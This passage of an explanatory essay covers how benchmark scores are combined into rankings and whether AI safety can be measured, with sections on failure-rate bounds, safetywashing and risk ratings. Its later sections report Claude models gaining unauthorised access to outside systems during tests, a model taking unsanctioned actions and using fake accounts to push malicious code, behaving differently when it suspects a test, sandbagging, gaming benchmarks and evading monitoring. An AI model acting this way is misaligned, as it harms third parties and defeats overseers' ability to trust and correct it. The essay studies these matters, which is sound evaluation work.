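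*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found such a cycle in real results on formal logic, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It compared three older models on accuracy, speed and output length, counting shorter output as better. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

A search through combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that they are typical. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

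### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three candidates. If we treat benchmarks as voters and models as candidates, the conditions are as follows:

- The rule must produce a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings the benchmarks give.
- If every benchmark puts A above B, the overall ranking must do so too.
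- No single benchmark may decide every comparison regardless of the others.
- The order of A and B must depend only on how each benchmark orders A and B, and not on which other models are on the list.

Majority comparison fails the condition that rules out cycles. Many leaderboards instead use the mean win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against all rivals across all benchmarks. This always gives a ranking, but the order of two models can depend on a third model.

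*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine benchmarks. Four of them rank three models A-B-C, three rank them B-C-A and two rank them C-A-B. A and B each win 10 of their 18 pairwise comparisons, so they tie. Adding a fourth model, D, changes the rankings to A-B-D-C, B-D-C-A and C-A-B-D, respectively. B beats D on all nine benchmarks, but A beats D on only six. B therefore leads with 19 wins to A's 16, although every benchmark still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

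Adding a model to a real leaderboard can change the order of the models already on it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### Ways out of the theorem

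Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), on comparing optimisation algorithms, notes that rules using more information than the order can avoid the theorem's impossibility result. An arithmetic mean, for example, never produces cycles, and a new model can't change the order of two others as long as it doesn't affect their scores. Artificial Analysis prevents later models from changing a model's AA-Briefcase rating by freezing the rating when the model joins the index. But averaging requires deciding how much a point on one benchmark is worth on another, which using only rankings was supposed to avoid.

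Another way out is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. Suppose we can line up the models, perhaps from small to large, so that each benchmark ranks one model highest and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority comparison then gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters, here benchmarks, is odd. The cycle above breaks this condition because A, B and C each come last on one benchmark, and under the condition the model in the middle of the line can never come last.

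Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and found that 41% met Black's condition on all 57 subjects. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, 99% did. Those metrics differ mainly in how strictly they match an answer's wording, so combining them is safe but adds little. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, majority comparison still gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases.

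An evaluator can also accept a partial ordering, which ranks A above B only if A is at least as good on every benchmark. This is safe but often leaves many models unranked against each other. In Fourati's data, Gemini 3 Pro would not rank above Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Claude leads by one point on SWE-Bench Verified. Gordienko and colleagues recommend a less strict alternative for cases where majority comparison produces no full ranking. The evaluator reports the model that beats every other or, if there is none, the smallest shortlist whose members all beat every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, an open platform for sharing machine-learning data, and obtained a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

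### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily the model rankings in 18 real benchmark suites change. Seven suites averaged scores and eleven used win rates. A suite's diversity is how much model rankings differ across its tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random.

For suites that average scores, they simulated replacing some of each task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. An algorithm then searched for the amount of noise in each task that would change the overall ranking most. For suites that use win rates, they searched for the weaker models whose addition would most change the ranking among the top fifth of models.

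More diverse suites were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and at most 12% of pairs swapped. The more varied Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of pairs swapped.

Halving the gaps on a task has the same effect on an average as halving the task's weight. The search could also randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task. So for averages, the study shows that the weights matter more when tasks disagree. This must be true at the extreme, since no weights can change the order if all the tasks agree. The useful finding is the size of the effect, since a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move about 45 places among 100 even when every task kept at least half of its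 answers. These are worst cases, and ordinary updates should change the rankings less.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer must train on to take a model to the top under different rules for combining scores, assuming that such training makes the model the best on those tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean, 12 under majority comparison and 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, it was 16 subjects under the arithmetic mean and 44.5 under the mean win rate.

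The mean win rate resists this kind of gaming because a task can give a model at most one win over each rival, however high its score. But under the same rule, adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. Leaderboard organizers who worry about training on the test might accept this drawback, especially if they control which models may enter.

Voters may also disagree because they want different things. LMArena asks people which of two answers they prefer, then ranks models by fitting one strength score to each model, much as Elo ratings do for chess players. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that when preferences differ, this way of scoring is wrong for the data and the scores need not represent what people want. It proposes methods from voting theory that would represent large, cohesive groups fairly.

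### One set of answers under 72 rules

The choice of rule matters less when the tests measure nearly the same thing. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) had 20 models attempt four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem by each model. They then ranked the models using 72 methods, including plain averages, voting rules and item response theory.

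On each problem set, between 19 and 34 methods ranked the models exactly as average accuracy did. The mean rank correlation with that order was between 0.93 and 0.95, so a typical method swapped about six of the 190 pairs of models. A few voting rules and methods that weighted problems by difficulty agreed with it much less, with correlations as low as 0.68.

Using only one attempt per problem caused more disagreement than the choice among most of these methods. With one attempt, even the best methods had a correlation of only about 0.86 with the ranking from all 80 attempts, and that was with all four problem sets combined. For closely related tests, an evaluator with a limited budget should therefore usually spend it on more attempts before refining the formula. This doesn't apply to a composite of accuracy, speed and cost, where more attempts would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

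### Defending the weights

Equal weights need justifying as much as any other weights. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) objects that a plain mean treats all metrics as the same kind of thing. Equal weights also don't give benchmarks equal influence. In Fourati's table, the four models' scores span 3 points on Global PIQA, a test of common sense, and 69 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, so ScreenSpot-Pro affects the differences between the models' averages about 20 times as much.

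One argument for unequal weights is that tasks differ in economic value. If employers spend ten times as much on programming as on translation, an index for investors might give programming ten times the weight. But wages are a poor guide to what matters to a hospital or a parent, and the price of a task may fall sharply once AI can do it cheaply. Statisticians who compile price indices also find that their weights go out of date as spending habits change. They publish the year their weights come from and revise them on a schedule, and the publisher of an AI index could do the same.

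Weights can also reflect statistical information. The ECI in effect gives more weight to benchmarks that are more informative about general capability, but these need not be the most important ones. Five similar mathematics tests may also outweigh one medical test simply because their scores are correlated. A defender can reply that importance is irrelevant when the aim is to estimate a trait, just as a doctor chooses a thermometer for its accuracy. That reply works only if the trait exists and the mathematics scores aren't correlated for some other reason, such as a shared style of question.

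When neither prices nor correlations can determine the weights, evaluators often rely on expert judgement. The ten abilities in Fourati's main example come from a theory of human intelligence, and each has a tenth of the weight. Weights within an ability also affect scores. GPT-5 scores about 60% for hearing with the experts' weights, which favour speech recognition, but 33% if the five parts of hearing count equally. Other experts might choose differently, and a theory of human abilities may not suit machines.

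Experts don't have to agree on exact weights if they agree on a range. In the example with scores of 90 and 30 against 70 and 48, A has the higher arithmetic mean whenever the first benchmark has more than about 47% of the weight. If every expert would give it at least 60%, their disagreement doesn't affect which one ranks higher. If their answers run from 40% to 60%, the index shouldn't rank one above the other.

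The most testable defence of a set of weights is that they predict a stated outcome, such as the share of freelance projects a model completes. An evaluator could choose the weights that best predict success for past models and check them on new ones. But few models have known outcomes, and with 17 benchmarks and 20 models, an evaluator can find weights that fit almost any set of outcomes. Developers may also train for the most heavily weighted tests, which would weaken the prediction. The check on new models would reveal both problems. If the weights fail it, equal weights may be a better choice. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that equal weights often predict surprisingly well.

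### What to report beside the headline number

A composite score should have a version number, because it can change even when the models don't. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that better grading had slightly raised scores in version 4.1.1, in which Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 63. O'Shei later reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Readers can treat the difference as a 2-point improvement only if both scores come from the same version or the publisher has put the two versions on a common scale.

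Readers also need to know how uncertain the number is, for example from intervals like those Epoch AI publishes for the ECI. For a ranking, publishers can resample the questions at random and see how often the order changes. When Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues did this for accuracy, speed and length, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the new samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

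The publisher should say what decision the index is for, how it treated missing scores, and over what range of weights the leading model stays ahead. It should also say whether another common averaging rule would change the ranking. If there is room for only one addition, the separate benchmark scores are the most useful, because readers can then leave out tests that don't matter to them and apply their own weights.

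## Whether safety can be measured as a quantity

To describe how safe an AI model is, people may cite its failure rate on a benchmark, an estimate of the harm it will do, the accident record of a product that uses it, or a written assessment. These four answers describe different things, and not all of them are numbers. For example, one written assessment by Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "low".

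### Four meanings of safety

The simplest meaning of safety is good behaviour on tests. If an evaluator puts a model in 1,000 situations where it could deceive a user, and it deceives the user in 20, its failure rate is 2%. Other people can repeat the count, and a developer can use it to compare versions of the model. The rate is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so 2% is twice 1%. But it measures only failures on these tests, and a model with half as many failures isn't necessarily twice as safe.

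Insurers and engineers often use "safety" to mean low expected harm. They list what could go wrong, multiply the probability of each accident by the harm it would do, and add up the results. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $50,000. The first fault's expected harm is $10,000 a year and the second's is $5,000. This method can combine very different hazards, and it shows whether a safeguard is worth its price. For example, halving the first risk is worth up to $5,000 a year. Expected harm is on a ratio scale if all the harms share a unit and the probabilities are known. Perrier points out that quantitative risk analysis needs variables of known scale types, which AI evaluation rarely supplies.

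In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system in use. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The landing legs probably produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software, as designed, shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. No part had broken, and testing the parts separately would not have revealed the danger, because it came from how they interacted.

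Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply this view to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. The danger depends on who sends the email, what it links to and whether a spam filter stops it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safeguards work best inside the model, and others in the system or setting around it. Both sides can be right, because the best place to reduce a risk isn't necessarily the best place to measure it. We can count accidents per hour or per use for a system in use, but the same model will have different rates in different products.

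Finally, safety can be a conclusion supported by an argument. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Like the validity arguments that Kane recommends for test scores, a safety case can draw on any relevant evidence, including reasons why an accident could not happen at all. It usually ends in a verdict instead of a number. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) differs slightly in that it states a level of risk, "very low, but not fully negligible", without arguing that this level is acceptable.

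| Meaning of safety | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour on tests | Failure rate | Ratio, for those tests |
| Low expected harm | Harm per year or per use | Ratio, if the harms share a unit |
| Safe system in use | Accidents per hour or per use | Ratio, for that system's past |
| Supported conclusion | Verdict or grade, such as "low" | Ordinal at most |

### Why safety is harder to measure than capability

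A capability score usually describes typical performance, whereas safety claims are often about the worst cases. If a model solves 90% of a benchmark's problems, it usually matters little which ones it misses. But if one request in 1,000 makes a model do something harmful, ordinary users will rarely send one, while an attacker who tries 5,000 different requests has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

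Capability and safety tests also provide different evidence. A model that proves a theorem has shown that it can, while a failed attempt may only mean that it was unlucky or refused. In safety tests, failures are more informative than successes. A model that deceives a user has shown that it will sometimes deceive users, but good behaviour may only mean that the test didn't include the situation in which the model would misbehave.

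### How many failures a perfect record allows

Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record less than 5% likely, so the trials give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

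At ten million uses a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't rule out 10,000. To rule out more than one failure a day, the evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

This problem also arises in aviation, where regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such low failure rates for software.

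Engineers calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts. If an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 times, it will happen once in 10,000. But if half of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, the figure is about one in 200. AI developers often use one language model to monitor another. The two may have similar training and blind spots, and there is no long record of failures from which to estimate how often both would fail together.

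The calculation for 3,000 trials also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator wrote 30 versions of each of 100 situations, a model that behaves well in one version will probably behave well in the other 29. If all 30 versions always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 3%. Test designers also tend to choose situations that are more dangerous than everyday use, so the failure rate on their tests may be too high for ordinary users, and the tests may still miss the situations that matter most.

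### What to count failures against

A failure rate also needs a denominator, and different denominators can give very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious, so the rate for all four cases was one in 120 million.

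In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%.

These figures are all correct, but they describe different settings. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to do such harm, while in all 43 runs one model had internet access and the same kind of task. The first two figures are also minimums, because a search can miss cases. AISI treats its own counts of cheating by models as lower bounds for the same reason. To predict accidents from any of these rates, a company would have to know how often its own use of the model resembles each setting.

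The first four cases also show why it is hard to separate a model's safety from a system's. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company blamed this error in a letter to Congress, denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. He also relays the reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepts that the matter could have been handled better. An accident count would be the same whether the cause was the error or misaligned goals, but better network settings would be enough only if the error was the whole cause.

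### Adding up unlike hazards

Suppose we test two models on ten hazards, one of which is catastrophic. Model A fails 1% of the tests on every hazard. Model B fails 10% of the tests on the catastrophic hazard and none on the other nine. Both have a mean failure rate of 1%.

The geometric mean, which penalised severe weaknesses in capability, doesn't help here. If we apply it to the success rates, A gets 99.0% and B gets 98.95%. If we apply it to the failure rates, B gets 0%, a perfect score, because nine of its failure rates are zero.

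To calculate expected harm, we have to decide how bad each failure is. If an ordinary failure does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophic one does 10,000, and all ten situations are equally common, B's expected harm is about ten times A's. If the catastrophic situation is a thousand times less common than each of the others, B's expected harm is only about five times A's, at 1 unit compared with 0.19. These two totals count one encounter with each of the nine other hazards and a thousandth of an encounter with the catastrophic one. The result depends mainly on how much harm the catastrophic failure does and how often that situation comes up, and neither test measured these.

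Even with perfect data, people would disagree about whether to measure safety by expected harm. The expected harm is the same for a certain loss of one life and a one in a million chance of losing a million lives. A society might reasonably care more about the second, because it may not recover from a large enough catastrophe. But some people think this gives too much weight to events that will probably never happen.

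We could instead judge each model by its worst failure rate, which is 1% for A and 10% for B. This rule favours A and avoids adding rates together, but it ignores severity. If B's one weakness were rude language, the rule would still prefer A, even though A sometimes fails catastrophically.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Even a good score on a single safety benchmark may mostly reflect the model's capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

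The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and extracted the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. Each model's capability score was its position on that component. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by their safety scores, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capability score.

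| Safety benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
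| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Several safety benchmarks were therefore at least as closely tied to general capability as ordinary capability tests are. QuALITY and GPQA, which had a correlation of 0.78, test reading and science. They count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

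They also show that the choice of formula can cause the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common test of this, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. Another is always 100% confident but is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, yet it gets a better Brier score, 0.10, because it makes fewer mistakes. Across the chat models, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a purer measure of calibration correlated with it at only 0.20.

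A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. If more capable models really do have fewer false beliefs, any valid test of false beliefs will correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues mostly accept this, but say that such a property will probably improve without special effort, so safety researchers should work on something else and developers shouldn't claim separate credit for the improvement.

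A benchmark that correlates negatively with capability still isn't independent of it. Ren and colleagues say that the weapons benchmark is not prone to safetywashing, because more capable models get worse scores. That is true, but with a correlation of −0.88, the benchmark ranks models in nearly the reverse order of their capability. Its scores are evidence of a real danger, but they add little information about which models are unusually safe for their capability.

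The correlations in the middle of the table are uncertain. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low, but with 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0 to 0.7. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. They range from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion, so size may explain much of the correlation between their scores.

MASK, a 2025 benchmark by some of the same researchers, was designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It compares what a model states under pressure with what it says it believes in a neutral setting. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which supports the view that a carefully designed test can measure something besides capability. No one appears to have published a full repeat of the 2024 analysis on today's models, so the "around half" figure may no longer hold.

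### Whether there is a general factor of safety

Capability benchmarks correlate positively with one another, which is why a general factor can summarise them. The correlations in *Safetywashing* show that safety benchmarks did not all do so. If two benchmarks have correlations a and b with capability, their correlation with each other must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

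For ETHICS and sycophancy, a is 0.82 and b is −0.67, which gives a range from about −0.97 to −0.13. For TruthfulQA and the biosecurity benchmark, the range is from −0.99 to −0.43. So if Ren and colleagues used the same models throughout, models that did better on one benchmark in each pair tended to do worse on the other. No single factor on which higher always means safer could summarise these scores.

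A general safety factor might still appear after subtracting the effect of capability. Perhaps some developers take more care than others, and their models are more honest, less sycophantic and less biased than expected for their capability. Researchers could test whether models that do better than expected on one safety benchmark also do better than expected on others. As with capability, they would need to allow for developers who train on the benchmarks.

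Some experimental evidence suggests that different unsafe behaviours can share a cause. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about a fifth of the time on a selected set. This did not happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. So at least one kind of training can worsen many behaviours together, but this doesn't show that all safety-relevant behaviours change together. Knowing how to make a weapon, for example, has little to do with good or bad character.

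### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This figure weakens the inference from the model's behavior in tests to its behavior in use, because that inference assumes the two are about the same. The figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better, since the model might have behaved the same way without it.

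Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, it will fail 0.04% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, it will fail 0.9% of them, over 20 times as often. In 3,000 trials, this model can be expected to fail about once, and it has a 30% chance of not failing at all. A model that failed 0.9% of all trials would be expected to fail 27 times and would almost certainly fail at least once.

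An evaluator could count only the trials in which the model shows no sign of suspicion. If it showed suspicion in 96% of 3,000 trials, 120 would be left. If it behaved well in all 120, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Even this bound assumes that the 120 situations are typical and that the model always writes down its suspicion. Anthropic describes an audit that drew its main examples from transcripts without stated suspicion, and says this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of suspicion.

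If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, running more trials of the same kind won't reduce the resulting error. It is more useful to compare how often the model suspects a test in evaluations with how often it does so in real use. If the two rates were similar, and suspicion had the same effect in both settings, tests would be a fair guide to the model's behavior in real use, however high the rates were.

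Models' awareness of being tested can also make safety rankings unreliable. After the incident in AISI's evaluation, both Anthropic and AISI tested several models and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. If the reason is improved training, the newer models are safer in this respect, but if it is that they were more aware of being evaluated, they may be no safer. Kaplan's audit scores for four Claude models leave the same doubt, since the best-behaved model was also the most inclined to suspect a test.

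Awareness of being tested is less of a problem for measuring capability, because a model that knows it is taking a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. But it can deliberately do badly, which matters when a safety argument depends on the claim that a model can't do something.

### What "low" risk means

In its latest assessment, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These ratings show the direction of the change but not whether the risk grew by a tenth or tenfold.

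The rating is the conclusion of an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, many of them in words of degree. For example, it claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such unknown misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

Multiplying such claims can give very different results, even when the words are read in ordinary ways. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 75% chance, the probability of unmitigated misalignment of this kind is 0.025%. If the same words mean 1 in 20 and 55%, the probability is 2.25%, which is 90 times as high.

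The claims also depend on each other. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to monitor them. If they lack this ability, the absence of observed misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it. Several later claims would lose support if the first were false. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more widespread awareness of evaluation among the limitations of its assessment.

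Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

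The two organisations therefore chose the same word for partly different reasons. A risk that is low because of good training may stay low in a more capable model trained in the same way, but if it is low because the model's capability is limited, the rating may not carry over to a more capable successor. Decision-makers most need to know why the risk is low, and they can't learn that from a scale that gives both cases the same grade.

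Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

In its review of an Anthropic assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence. In May, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI automating research, though the rating could still be correct.

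METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are consistent because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed well before catastrophe becomes likely. But someone who wants a single safety grade would have to decide whether it should reflect the current level of risk or whether the threshold has been crossed.

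### How much present evidence allows

A partial ordering, applied to hazards instead of benchmarks, requires the fewest assumptions because we don't have to agree on how bad each hazard is. A model that fails 0.5% of the tests on each of the ten hazards ranks above model A whatever weights we choose, while A and B remain unranked because each fails less often than the other on some hazard. Noise will leave many more pairs unranked. If two models are equally safe and chance decides which does better on each of ten hazards, one will come out ahead on all ten only about once in 500 comparisons. The ordering describes safety in use only if the models are equally likely to behave differently when they suspect a test.

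A bounded probability is more useful where the evidence can support one. It suits failures that are common enough to observe and mild enough to survive, such as giving a customer wrong advice, because real use can supply the trials. A service with ten million uses a day has 30 million in three days. If its operator would detect half of all failures and finds none in that time, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about two in ten million, or two failures a day. Because the uses are real, this largely avoids the problem of the model knowing it is being tested, as long as the model doesn't hide its failures from the operator. The bound covers only that model, that system and that kind of use.

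Nobody can collect evidence about catastrophes in this way, because even one failure would be too many. A reasoned argument can include facts that a count of trials doesn't contain, such as which capabilities a model would need to cause the harm. METR agrees with the "low" rating mainly because of a fact of this kind. The bounds and orderings can then serve as premises in the argument, each limited to the conditions in which it was established.

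People may write the argument in a safety case to fit its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, largely because the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this bias, and argues that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe.

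AI developers have fewer settled safety methods than aircraft makers had. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems might try to weaken people's control over them. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Cotra also thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence, even over a period of months.

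For catastrophic risk, present evidence supports at most a reasoned argument that ends in a rough grade. Adding a probability can still be useful, because "about 1%" is easier to challenge than "low", but it would be the writer's judgement, not a measured rate. The writer should also state what would overturn the argument. A "low" rating based on a model's inability to do something should lapse when a new model can do it, even if the new model has a better record on every safety test.
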